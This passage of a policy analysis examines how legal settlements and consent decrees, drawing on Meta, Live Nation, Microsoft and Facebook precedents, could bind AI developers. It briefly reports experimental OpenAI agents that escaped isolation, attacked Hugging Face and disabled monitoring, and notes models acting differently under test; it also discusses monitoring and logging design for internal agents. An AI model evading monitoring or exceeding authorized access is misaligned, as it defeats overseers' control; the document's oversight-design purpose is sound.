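Public Citizen and other nonprofits have demanded far more. On November 12, 2026, they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

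This suit probably gives the plaintiffs little bargaining power. Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, and they must show that the practice cost them money or property. In 2023 California's supreme court let organizations meet that test by showing they had diverted resources to fight the practice, so the nonprofits may meet it too. A judge would still be very reluctant to stop an industry's main research under a general consumer law. The nonprofits might have more bargaining power if the judge lets them demand internal documents about risks that executives have discussed in public.

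### The European Commission

The European Commission has a more direct route to a safety settlement than American authorities, none of which has a procedure designed for this purpose. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model with systemic risk and ask the developer to reduce the risk if the evaluation raises serious concerns. It can also tell the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. Before making such a request, it can hold talks with the developer under Article 93 and accept binding commitments instead.

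The Act's maximum fine of 3% would be €900 million for a developer with worldwide turnover of €30 billion, compared with €3 billion under the antitrust limit. Losing access to European customers could cost more than the fine, but developers may doubt that the Commission would take a step as drastic as cutting off a model that businesses already use.

The Commission could not use these powers against developers until August 2026. In October it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

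Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to the incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental versions, so OpenAI can say that the exemption covers them. The exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions", and the Commission could point out that the agents reached real companies' systems. But the Act defines such testing as something a company does intentionally, and OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated.

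The developers have a good argument about the incidents. It becomes weaker once a developer releases a version of the model in Europe, because the Act then requires the developer to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. The Commission could ask how the developer tested that model and what went wrong. Investigating a released model would therefore give the Commission a stronger basis for demanding commitments than a case limited to the July attack.

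### What the states got from Meta

The best measure of what American states can extract from a large technology company is their settlement with Meta over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram. Attorneys general from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories announced it on August 26, 2026. Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay $12 billion, plus about another $5 billion if its main competitors accept similar obligations.

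The conduct terms are unusually specific. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists these among them:

- By default, users under 18 get two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6am. Only a parent can lift these limits.
- By default, Meta must block notifications to them at night and during school hours.
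- Meta may not show them like counts or offer them filters that imitate cosmetic procedures.
- Meta must offer them a feed that isn't personalized.
- Meta must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

Meta must also accept an independent auditor. Most of the duties last 10 years, and the courts that enter the judgments can enforce or change them, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

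The states were in a strong position by the time Meta settled. In June a federal judge had refused to dismiss their claims before trial, and Meta settled in the second week of the trial, after a former safety leader at the company had testified. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, credited the settlement to pending legislation in California and "devastating evidence" from the trial. Meta had also settled a Kentucky school district's case that May, less than four weeks before its trial date, according to *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (Reuters, 2026). A developer is therefore unlikely to offer its best terms soon after an authority sues.

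The money was large in absolute terms but small for Meta. Meta has ten years to pay a maximum of $17.1 billion, which is about 8.5% of its 2025 revenue. Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* reports that revenue as $201 billion. Florida refused to join the settlement, and its attorney general called the sum "peanuts". New Mexico also stayed out and has won a $25 billion judgment against Meta, more than the whole coalition will receive, according to Keller's *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (2026). That judgment came in a data privacy case, though, so it doesn't show what the child-safety claims were worth.

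Holding out did not obviously help Texas, which settled separately for about $1 billion, or roughly $32 per resident. California's share of the joint deal is at least $1.5 billion, or about $38 per resident.

The states did not get everything they wanted on conduct either. Meta can keep infinite scroll, which loads new posts without end, and can still offer teenagers personalized feeds. Meetali Jain, director of the litigation group Tech Justice Law, said the deal relies too much on parental controls and too little on changing the design. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, regards such disappointments as a normal result of compromise. But the gaps also suggest that Meta gave up features it could do without. An AI developer would probably likewise agree to publish more reports before it agreed to let anyone delay a release.

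*Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) describes concerns that the states won concessions from Meta that would be unconstitutional if a law or court order imposed them. Keller makes a similar criticism and adds that the users affected, including children, had no real chance to object. For AI, the constitutional problem would be most serious in settlements about what chatbots may say. Rules about isolating test environments restrict speech much less, though a duty to publish test results could still raise a First Amendment question.

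The payment tied to competitors is the most relevant term for AI. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent obligations, Meta must pay the extra money and tighten its own limits to one hour a day, with no access from 10pm to 7am. In its announcement, Meta (2026) urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. A similar clause could suit AI developers, who fear that careful testing will let a competitor release first. A developer could accept a basic standard now and a stricter one that starts when its main competitors sign.

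Keller has found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. The incentive is troubling because it rewards states for signing up more companies, even if the terms are weak. TikTok settled with Alabama a month later for $116.2 million, and will pay another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. Keller judges TikTok's product commitments much weaker than Meta's. An AI settlement with a similar clause would need to define "equivalent" strictly, or the first weak deal could trigger the payment.

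### Why a share offering adds pressure

OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, filed confidentially for a stock market listing shortly before the 42-state investigation became public. Anthropic filed in October 2026, after the FTC confirmed its investigation. US securities law requires a company selling shares to tell buyers about important lawsuits and risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. An open case is hard to describe because nobody knows what a judge might order. If that uncertainty cut OpenAI's valuation by just 1%, its shareholders would lose about $8.5 billion, half the maximum Meta could have to pay.

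A settlement replaces this uncertainty with a known cost. The pressure to settle should be greatest in the months before a company sells its shares, and weaker once it has the money. An authority that wants to use this pressure needs its evidence and proposed terms ready before the sale. California may be too early in its case to do that, since it is still asking for basic information about the incidents.

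A planned stock market listing may make a developer want to settle quickly without necessarily producing strong safety terms. Investors can absorb a one-time payment, but settlement terms that could delay new models would threaten the growth they are paying for. The developer would therefore rather offer cash and promises that match its existing safety framework. Authorities also like cash because it is easy to announce, so they may accept too little change in how the developer tests its models.

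## Writing terms that can be checked

A promise constrains a developer only if someone can later tell whether the developer kept it. This is hard to arrange because, as Kwoka and Moss argue in *Behavioral Merger Remedies*, negotiators can rarely describe the unwanted conduct completely. They point to four drawbacks that the Justice Department recognized in its 2004 guide to merger remedies and dropped from the 2011 revision. The government has to pay for monitoring, the company looks for ways around the terms, the terms may block useful conduct, and they adapt poorly when the market changes. Drafting can reduce all four, though a term that is cheap to monitor is often easy to evade.

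### Four kinds of terms

A settlement can forbid an act, require a procedure, require a result, or change who makes a decision.

| Kind of term | Example for an AI developer | What checking it takes | Common way around it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibition | Agents under test may not have internet access | Searching for breaches the company would rather hide | Do something similar, or give another reason for the act |
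| Required procedure | Run a named hacking test before every release | Reading records | Run the test badly, or ignore the result |
| Required result | Agents must fail at least 99% of staged escape attempts | Repeated measurement | Choose easy attempts |
| Change in who decides | A safety committee must approve each release | Reading minutes, then judging whether the committee was independent | Control who sits on the committee and what it hears |

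Prohibitions are easy to check when the banned act leaves something to inspect. RealPage's decree bans training on lease data less than 12 months old, and an inspector can look at the dates. Prohibitions are much harder to check when a breach depends on what someone knew or intended. In 2011 the Justice Department let Google buy ITA, a flight-search software company, on the condition that confidential information about competitors stayed behind a firewall. According to Kwoka, the decree let employees who changed jobs inside the company use whatever they remembered, provided they had not deliberately memorized it for later use. An investigator could not realistically prove that an employee had memorized something for that purpose. A ban on releasing a model that the developer "knows" to be dangerous would be hard to enforce for a similar reason, and would also give the developer a reason not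 to find out.

Procedures leave records, so it is usually easy for an authority to confirm that a test took place. The records are weaker evidence of how hard the developer tried, because a developer could satisfy a bare duty to test by giving the model poor tools and a single attempt. The term should therefore specify the tools, the minimum number of attempts, and what the developer must do if the model crosses the threshold.

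Terms that require a result come closest to what the authority wants and leave the company free to choose its methods. One example is Meta's promise to respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Meta receives many such reports, so an auditor can easily measure the percentage, although an automated reply might count as a response. Results are much harder to verify when failures are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 uses takes about 300,000 trials without a single failure. The trials also have to resemble real use, and models sometimes behave differently when they recognize a test.

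A settlement term that changes who decides doesn't go out of date with each new model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, can halt a release whatever the model's capabilities. But minutes don't show whether the members understood the risk, or whether managers told them about it early enough to affect the decision. A decision-maker with real power can also make a bad decision. Such a term probably works best alongside a procedure that requires the developer to give the decision-makers specific evidence.

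### Live Nation's promise not to retaliate

Live Nation is the largest concert promoter in the United States, and Ticketmaster sells tickets on behalf of venues. When the two merged in 2010, the Justice Department worried that the merged company would tell venues to use Ticketmaster or lose Live Nation's concerts. The settlement included structural terms, including the sale of Paciolan, a smaller ticketing business, but it relied on behavioral terms to stop this pressure. The Justice Department's *Final Judgment* (2010) barred the company from retaliating against a venue for choosing another ticket seller and from making its concerts conditional on the venue using Ticketmaster.

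The decree's definition of retaliation made a breach very hard to prove. Live Nation broke the ban only if it withheld concerts from a venue, or offered them on worse terms, "for the purpose of punishing or disciplining" the venue. Seeking a better deal with a competing venue did not count. The decree also let the company bundle its services and use its own business judgment, as long as it respected the bans. If Live Nation stopped bringing shows to a venue that had dropped Ticketmaster, that alone did not prove a violation or create a presumption of one, so an investigator needed a witness or a document that revealed the motive.

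Some of these limits had a reasonable purpose. Promoters move concerts for many ordinary reasons, and without any protection Live Nation might have had to keep booking a bad venue to avoid an accusation of retaliation. But the parties could have agreed, for example, to presume retaliation after a sharp fall in bookings and let Live Nation rebut it with its booking records. The company holds the evidence of its own reasons, so it can produce that evidence more easily than the government can find it.

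The reporting duties also did not cover retaliation, which was the main risk. The company had to send regular sworn statements about the Paciolan sale and about a software license for AEG, a competing concert company. The department could inspect records, interview staff and order an independent audit at the company's expense, but it had to ask first, and the decree provided no standing monitor to tell it when to ask. One minor term was much easier to check. A venue that left Ticketmaster under an existing contract could request its ticketing data and had to receive them within 45 days, so the venue itself would know if the deadline was missed.

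In January 2020 the Justice Department told the court that Live Nation had repeatedly broken its promises since 2012. Its *Motion to Modify Final Judgment and Enter Amended Final Judgment* (2020) describes incidents at six unnamed venues, the latest in March 2019. Live Nation denied the allegations.

At one venue, a Live Nation promoter came to a meeting meant to cover only ticketing and threatened to withhold concerts. Live Nation had expected to book three or four shows there each year, but it booked none in the year after the venue chose a competitor. A Ticketmaster vice president allegedly told another venue that "if you move in that direction, you won't see any Live Nation shows". A third venue had a competitive offer from another ticket seller but renewed with Ticketmaster because switching seemed too risky.

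This last case shows why counting withheld concerts would miss many breaches: a threat that works leaves the bookings unchanged. Live Nation replied that the department had found six isolated episodes among some 5,000 ticketing deals, according to Pollstar, a concert trade publication. But that rate of about 0.1% includes only venues that had talked to the department, which withheld their names to protect them. The department also said that venues now expected retaliation as a matter of course, in which case Live Nation would seldom need to threaten them explicitly.

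Live Nation also argued that the decree's wording stopped it only from withholding all of its concerts from a venue, so it could withhold some, as Kwoka recounts. It disputed whether a ban on withholding the "provision of live entertainment events" covered the concerts themselves or only the services needed to put them on. The department considered the original language clear but used part of the new settlement to rewrite it.

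### What the 2020 rewrite fixed

The department announced the new deal in December 2019, and the court entered it on January 28, 2020. The Justice Department's *[Proposed] Amended Final Judgment* (2020) addressed many of the failures directly:

- The bans now covered threats about "one or more" concerts, and the government no longer had to identify the particular shows withheld.
- The department would select an independent monitor, with the court's approval, and Live Nation would pay.
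- Live Nation had to report any potential violation within seven days of its managers learning of it, and describe it in detail within 30 days. Its chief executive had to certify compliance every year.
- Venues would receive a copy of the decree and an invitation to contact the government.
- The government could prove a violation by showing that it was more likely than not, and each one carried a $1 million penalty.

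The amended decree extended the bans to the end of 2025, long enough for most venues to go through at least one contract cycle. But it kept the hardest part of the 2010 wording, which required the government to prove a purpose to punish. A drop in bookings was still not enough on its own.

The penalty was also smaller than it looks, because all the threats made to one venue during a contract cycle counted as a single violation, with another $1 million due if the company then retaliated. The department said a single concert can bring a venue hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $300,000 a show, a venue that lost four shows a year would lose $1.2 million in the first year, and most ticketing contracts last three to five years. The penalty would go to the government, so a venue that reported a threat risked far more than it could gain.

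Live Nation paid $3 million toward the government's costs but no penalty for its past conduct. In a February 2020 letter to the Justice Department, published by TicketNews (2020), the American Antitrust Institute objected that the amended decree repeated a decade-old enforcement error. The department had not asked for public comments this time because it believed the changes only clarified and strengthened the existing terms.

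### The 2024 suit and the jury's verdict

In May 2024, with the amended decree still in force, the department and a group of states sued Live Nation again, this time seeking to separate it from Ticketmaster. The department settled on March 9, 2026, a week into the trial. Most of the states kept litigating and won a unanimous verdict on April 15. According to *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026), the jury found that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolized ticketing for major concert venues and that fans had overpaid by an average of $1.72 per ticket.

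The verdict is strong evidence that the decree did not preserve competition, but weaker evidence that Live Nation broke the decree, because the jury was deciding whether the company had violated antitrust law. The jury also found that Live Nation had forced artists who wanted to play its large amphitheaters to use it as their promoter. The 2010 bans protected venue owners and did not mention artists, so Live Nation could have complied with them fully and still done this.

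By late November 2026, the judge was still reviewing the federal settlement and had not ruled on Live Nation's requests to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial. Live Nation plans to appeal if the judge denies those requests. A trial on the states' proposed remedies, including a breakup, could begin in February 2027.

That settlement would extend the old decree by eight years and add very different terms. Exclusive ticketing contracts could last no more than four years. Ticketmaster's service fees at Live Nation's amphitheaters could not exceed 15%, and outside promoters there could sell up to half their tickets through other platforms. Live Nation would also give up 13 exclusive booking agreements with amphitheaters, according to MLex's *US DOJ files impact statement on Live Nation deal* (2026). The penalty for a violation would rise to $5 million, according to the Bloomberg Government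 opinion article *Live Nation’s DOJ Settlement Is Good Deal for States, Consumers*.

An auditor could check most of these limits by reading contracts and sales data, without having to judge anyone's motives, which is an improvement on the 2010 terms. The limits may still be too weak. The National Independent Venue Association says the deal leaves Live Nation's main source of power intact, and AEG (2026) told the department that it had seen firsthand how hard the company's exclusionary conduct is to detect and remedy. AEG competes with Live Nation in both concerts and ticketing, so it would benefit from stricter terms. The department responds that its deal would free artists and venues much sooner than anything the states could win, according to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*.

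### What AI companies have already promised

AI companies have accepted several narrow commitments since 2024, mostly about copyright, personal data and advertising claims. There is little public evidence about whether the companies have complied, but the commitments are still useful as examples of drafting.

Anthropic made a behavioral commitment in a private lawsuit. Music publishers had sued because its chatbot, Claude, could reproduce song lyrics, and they asked for a preliminary injunction. In January 2025 the court approved a stipulated agreement that settled part of that request. Anthropic agreed to keep the guardrails it already used against reproducing lyrics and to apply consistent ones to future models. It may change the guardrails as long as it doesn't make them materially less effective. If the publishers report a failure, Anthropic must investigate and either explain how it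 will fix the problem or state that it won't.

Like a promise to keep running existing safety tests, this term constrains the company only if it would otherwise have weakened its guardrails. A state could use the same approach to stop a developer from weakening its safety framework. But the stipulation does not include a numerical measure of the guardrails' effectiveness, so the two sides could disagree about whether a change was material. The publishers can test Claude themselves by asking for lyrics, which partly makes up for this vagueness. They could not test a safeguard on a model that Anthropic uses only internally. Complaints under the stipulation go to Anthropic first, so the public may not hear about them unless the publishers return to court.

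X, the social network, gave Ireland's Data Protection Commission a much more precise undertaking. The regulator had gone to the Irish High Court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by X's sister company xAI. In August 2024, X agreed to stop using personal data from posts it had collected between May 7 and August 1, 2024. In September it made the promise permanent, and the regulator ended the case.

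The dates make a breach easy to define but do little to help anyone detect one, since only someone with access to the training records can tell which posts were used to train Grok. They also limit what the undertaking covers. In April 2025 the regulator opened a broader inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok. The inquiry does not mean that X broke the undertaking, but it suggests that the undertaking had not settled that broader question.

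In 2024, the Texas attorney general reached an agreement with Pieces Technologies over the advertised accuracy of its software, which summarizes patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. (A hallucination is false output that the model presents as fact.) Texas alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed that if it advertises such figures, it will explain what they mean and how it calculated them. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably foreseeable harmful uses of its products.

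Hospitals can check whether they received these explanations. Checking the figure would take roughly the 300,000 error-free trials described above, with a doctor reviewing each summary. Pieces could also comply by no longer advertising a figure, which would make its marketing more honest without making its summaries more accurate. A safety settlement that only regulates what a developer says about its tests has the same weakness.

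DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, ended an investigation by Italy's competition authority with similar promises. The authority had objected that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough about hallucinations. In a decision announced in January 2026, it accepted commitments to make the warnings more prominent and easier to understand, including in Italian. Anyone in Italy can check for the warnings by opening the chatbot, but the authority would need to survey or test users to find out whether they then trust false answers less.

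None of these four commitments deals with severe risk or requires a developer to test for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights or control agents inside the company. Anthropic's comes closest technically, because filters that block lyrics work much like filters that block instructions for making a weapon. The consequences of failure are very different, though. Waiting for complaints makes sense for lyrics, because a publisher that finds a leaked lyric can complain and be compensated. A safeguard against weapons has to work before anyone outside the company notices a failure.

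The 2025 judgment against Google over its search monopoly reaches further into the AI business, but Judge Amit Mehta imposed it after a trial. He barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute Search, the Chrome browser, Google Assistant or the Gemini AI app, and limited to one year any agreement that makes its search engine or AI app the default. Google must also share some search data with qualified competitors. Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome. The order runs for six years, and a committee of technical experts helps the government enforce it.

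Phone makers and browser companies are parties to the Google deals that Mehta restricted, so they will also have copies of the evidence. That should make the distribution terms easier to enforce than most promises about AI. Google appealed in January 2026, and it is too early to judge the effect on competition. The judgment doesn't address whether Gemini is safe, and it could add to the pressure on developers to release quickly if it helps competing AI apps reach more users.

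### Rewriting a vague promise

Suppose a developer offers to "maintain adequate monitoring of internally deployed agents". The promise covers an important risk, but the developer and the authority could disagree for years about what is adequate. A court might also refuse to enforce it. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a reasonable data-security program, because the order did not specify what the company had to do.

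A more precise version, with illustrative figures, might read:

> The company must log every action its internally deployed agents take. A human or automated reviewer must check at least 99% of those actions within 24 hours, measured monthly. The company must keep the logs for two years. It must notify the attorney general within 72 hours of learning that an agent has evaded monitoring or gained access the company did not authorize. The company must also suspend the model involved from internal use as an agent within four hours of learning of either event, and keep it suspended until the company has found and fixed the cause.

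An outsider could now check most of the promise against records, but the developer could keep all of it without making its agents any safer.

If a settlement requires a developer to review 99% of its AI agents' actions, and the agents take 10 million actions a month, the developer can leave 100,000 of them unreviewed. Most actions are routine, such as opening a file, so the unreviewed 1% could include everything done by the few agents that can change security settings. If the developer expands its use of agents and they take ten times as many actions, it can leave a million unreviewed each month. The authority should ask for review of 99% of the actions in each category, and of all actions that involve model weights, access permissions or outside systems.

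Full coverage would not guarantee a good review, because a cheap automated reviewer could read every action and flag none. To test for this, someone independent of the monitoring team could plant 100 harmless imitations of misconduct each quarter and count how many the reviewer catches. If it catches 95, its true detection rate is probably between about 89% and 98%. That estimate applies only to the kinds of misconduct the testers imitated, and it means little if the developer has tuned the reviewer on the same examples.

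**Log retention.** A clause requiring two years of logs does little good if nobody can search them or if they omit the instructions an agent received. An agent might also alter them, much as OpenAI's agents were able to disable monitoring. The clause should list what each entry must contain and require that logs be stored where agents cannot edit or delete them. Even then, logs mainly help people reconstruct an incident, and they reduce risk only if someone uses them to change how the agents run.

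A notice deadline that starts when the developer "learns" of an incident rewards slow detection. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack days later, from Hugging Face, so a 72-hour deadline would not have started until then. The deadline could instead run from the first internal alert or outside complaint, and the developer could be required to state how long the incident went undetected. Live Nation's amended decree required notice of "potential" violations. Without that word, a company can wait for its lawyers to decide whether a violation occurred. Under these broader terms, a developer could bury serious incidents among hundreds of trivial ones, so the clause should also require it to rank them by severity.

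If the pause rule covers only "the model involved," a developer could suspend that model and carry on with a nearly identical version. It could also fix the one software flaw that an agent used without addressing why the agent looked for it. The pause should cover related models with similar access, and someone outside the team that runs the agents should decide when to restart.

The pause rule could also make monitoring worse. If every detected incident stops valuable work, employees have a reason to make the alerts less sensitive. To reduce that incentive, a settlement could require a short, limited pause when the developer's own monitoring catches the incident, and a longer and broader one when an outsider discovers it. The planted tests would also help detect weakened monitoring, because a less sensitive reviewer should start to miss them.

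All these repairs make the clause longer, and each new definition gives lawyers something else to work around. The definitions may also become outdated. A rule that counts agents' "actions" could make little sense in three years if agents work differently by then. The authority could ask for a review of the definitions every six months. The old ones would stay in force until both sides agreed on new ones, so that the developer would gain nothing by stalling.

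Live Nation's amended decree contains a broader safeguard. Courts normally hold a company in contempt only for breaking a clear and unambiguous order, but Live Nation agreed that a court could interpret the decree in light of its purpose of restoring competition, and could punish a breach of any term stated in reasonable detail, even one that was not clear on its face. An AI settlement could likewise state that its purpose is to detect and stop agents that act beyond their authorization. Replacing a suspended model with a near copy would then probably be a breach, even if no term specifically banned it. A developer could fairly object that it can't predict how a judge would apply that purpose to a technology neither side fully understands. It might accept the purpose clause more readily if it could also ask the authority for written approval before making a change.

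## Who checks compliance, and what past monitors caught and missed

Even a well-drafted term needs someone to read the logs, repeat the tests and interview the staff. The authority that made the deal usually does this itself, as the OECD notes for antitrust commitments. But few authorities employ people who can follow a technology company's daily work, so they have turned to outsiders: a team of experts inside the company, an assessor the company hires, or a monitor whom a court or prosecutors approve.

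### The experts on Microsoft's campus

In 2001 a federal appeals court held that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly by obstructing the Netscape browser and Sun's Java software. Programs written for either could run on other operating systems, so both threatened to make Windows less necessary. The court also threw out an order to break up the company. Microsoft then negotiated a consent decree with the Justice Department and some of the states that had sued. It took effect in November 2002 and was due to last five years.

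The decree created a Technical Committee of three software experts. The government side chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third, according to the text attached to the Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Modify Final Judgment* (2006). Nobody who had worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the past year could serve, and members had to wait two years after serving before working for either. Microsoft paid the bills, but on terms the government approved. If Microsoft thought a bill was too high, it had to prove that to the judge.

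The committee had a permanent office on Microsoft's campus in Redmond, Washington. Its members could interview employees, copy documents, study the Windows source code and hire engineers to help. Ron Schnell, a software developer, ran the organization from 2005 to 2011, according to the American Antitrust Institute's *Making Big Tech Antitrust Remedies Stick Beyond the Courtroom*.

The committee reported to the government every six months and had to report any suspected breach immediately. Its members could not speak publicly about their work, testify in court or let anyone use their findings as evidence, so the government would have had to gather its own evidence to prove a violation. These limits probably made Microsoft's employees more willing to talk to the committee.

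Most of the committee's work came to concern the term that required Microsoft to let competitors license its communications protocols, the rules by which Windows computers exchange information with Microsoft's servers. With a license, a competitor could build a server that worked with Windows as well as Microsoft's own servers did. But a license was of little use without an accurate description of the protocols, and Microsoft had never written one, even for its own staff. It delivered 5,000 pages of documentation in August 2002.

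The committee's engineers checked those pages for accuracy by trying to build working software from them, as a competitor would, and recorded every problem. By the spring of 2006, so many problems were unresolved that Robert Muglia, a senior vice president at Microsoft, concluded that fixing them one at a time was not working, and the company started to rewrite the documentation (Page and Childers, 2009, *Measuring Compliance with Compulsory Licensing Remedies in the American Microsoft Case*).

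Microsoft agreed to extend the licensing term by two years, to November 2009, and promised not to oppose a further extension of up to three years. Microsoft (2006) described the extension as voluntary. The modified decree named Muglia as the executive responsible for the rewrite. Microsoft also agreed to refund all royalties until the government judged the documentation substantially complete, which gave it a financial reason to finish. Its staff working on compliance grew from 10 in July 2003 to 210 in May 2006 and 630 in January 2008.

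Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly wrote in 2008 that Microsoft had cooperated well but was still "culpable for this inexcusable delay" because it should have assigned enough people sooner. Some of the states had asked her to extend the other terms of their judgments by five years, and she extended them by two, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Gets Two More Years of Court Oversight*. The Justice Department had opposed any extension of those terms.

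By 2009 the rewritten documentation was nearly 30,000 pages long. The committee moved engineers from building software to reading the text closely, and they began finding problems faster. The Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2009) announced another extension, to May 2011, so that the committee could finish its review.

On December 31, 2010, the committee had 6,018 open problems with Microsoft's documentation on its list, many times the previous peak. It had agreed to submit no new problems after that day, and it found far more that December than anyone had expected. The documentation had probably not become worse. The count depended on how hard the engineers looked as well as on the quality of the documentation. A settlement that penalizes a developer whenever a monitor's count rises would therefore penalize it when the monitor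 searches harder, even if the developer's compliance hasn't changed.

Microsoft and the committee resolved nearly all of these problems within four months, according to the Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2011). The committee took over revising one group of documents to speed up the work. The decree expired on May 12, 2011, three and a half years late.

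Complaints from competitors would not have exposed most of these faults. In mid-April 2011, licensees had identified only 30 of the 837 problems still outstanding.

### Whether Microsoft's compliance helped competition

In 2007 the governments that had sued Microsoft disagreed about what the decree had achieved. Six states and the District of Columbia, known as the California Group (2007), told the court that the decree had made little or no discernible difference to the market. Microsoft's share of operating systems for personal computers with Intel-compatible chips was 93% in 1991 and 92% in 2006. Its share of server operating systems, the market the protocol licenses concerned most directly, rose from 55% to 72% between 2002 and 2006. Its browser share fell from 95% to 85%, but the group did not attribute that decline to the decree.

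The Justice Department and five other states argued that the decree had worked. In the department's *Review of the Final Judgments* (2007), they pointed to new competition from browsers such as Firefox and to Dell's decision to sell computers with Linux instead of Windows. They also said the decree was never meant to reduce Microsoft's market share by a particular amount, because no court had found that Microsoft acquired its monopoly illegally.

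The two sides were fairly close on whether the decree constrained Microsoft. The California Group knew of no direct breach of the bans on retaliation and exclusive deals, and accepted that government scrutiny may have helped. But it said Microsoft had abandoned most of the banned practices before the decree began, so the bans may have changed little.

The licensing program made Microsoft document protocols it had never documented before, but the competitive benefit was small. The California Group counted 29 licensees in 2007. Of these, 13 were selling products, and nine of those 13 described their products as complements to Microsoft's servers. By 2011 there were 49 licensees, and 24 were selling products. Page and Childers think most developers did not need the protocols, because they had other ways to connect to Windows. They also argue that Apple and web-based programs had become much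 greater threats to Windows than anything the licenses could produce.

The Department of Justice's *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011) credited the expiring decree with helping to create the conditions for cloud computing and mobile devices to challenge Windows. That may be partly true, but nobody has measured how much later those products would have arrived without the decree. Although the committee was good at making Microsoft comply, it could not make the licensing term a good remedy.

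### The assessor Facebook hired

The FTC accused Facebook in 2011 of telling users they could keep information private and then letting others see it. For example, the FTC said that when a user restricted a post to friends, the apps those friends used could still collect the information. Facebook settled, and in 2012 the FTC issued a 20-year order that banned such deception and required a privacy program. Every two years an outside professional had to assess whether the program worked. Facebook selected and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, subject to the FTC's approval.

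Facebook's management wrote a statement describing the company's privacy controls, and PwC tested whether those controls existed and operated as described. This method can reveal that a company fails to follow its own procedures, but it is much worse at revealing risks the procedures ignore, because management's description determines what the assessor tests. Facebook also had to send the FTC only the first assessment, and later ones only if the FTC asked for them.

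In 2014 the researcher Aleksandr Kogan used a personality quiz on Facebook to collect data for Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Roughly 300,000 people installed the app, but it also collected data about their friends, a practice the FTC had described in 2011. Facebook later estimated that the app may have collected data on 87 million people. Facebook learned from a newspaper report in December 2015 that Kogan had passed on the data, and it asked him and the firm to delete it. It did not tell the affected users until 2018.

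PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2017 and concluded that they were working effectively. The redacted version of the assessment that the FTC released did not mention Cambridge Analytica.

PwC did find one related weakness in 2013, when it reported limited evidence that Facebook had checked whether phone makers with access to users' data followed its rules. The public learned of this only in 2018, because the passage was blacked out in the released version of the assessment. A problem that an assessor finds can therefore go unfixed if the people who could apply pressure never see the finding.

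In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, and to accept a stricter order. The new assessor had to gather facts and run tests itself, and could not rely primarily on what management said. The FTC could remove the assessor as well as approve it, and the order forbade Facebook to mislead the assessor. Facebook also had to create an independent privacy committee on its board, review the privacy risks of each new product before release, and report incidents affecting 500 or more users within 30 days. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance personally, and faced civil and criminal penalties for a false certification.

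The new assessor was more critical. In May 2023 the FTC said the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program that put the public at substantial risk. The agency also alleged that some apps had kept receiving data after Facebook said it had cut them off, and that a coding error had let children using Messenger Kids talk to people their parents had not approved. It proposed to bar the company, by then called Meta, from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that its privacy program complied with the order, and from profiting from minors' data.

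Meta disputed these preliminary findings, called the FTC's proposal a political stunt, and argued in court that the agency had no power to rewrite the order. One federal judge refused to halt the proceeding in November 2023 and another refused in March 2024, but a year after making its proposal the FTC had still not changed the order. Better assessments gave the agency better information but no quick way to act on it.

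### Monitors for companies that avoid prosecution

Under a deferred prosecution agreement, the company typically proposes several candidates for monitor and pays the one prosecutors choose. Prosecutors do not always require a monitor, and Boeing's 2021 agreement had none.

The process used to be less orderly. In 2007 Chris Christie, then the chief federal prosecutor in New Jersey, chose the firm of his former boss, John Ashcroft, to monitor Zimmer, a maker of artificial joints. Zimmer expected to pay the firm $28 million to $52 million for 18 months of monitoring. After public criticism, the Justice Department adopted rules in 2008 to prevent conflicts of interest in choosing monitors.

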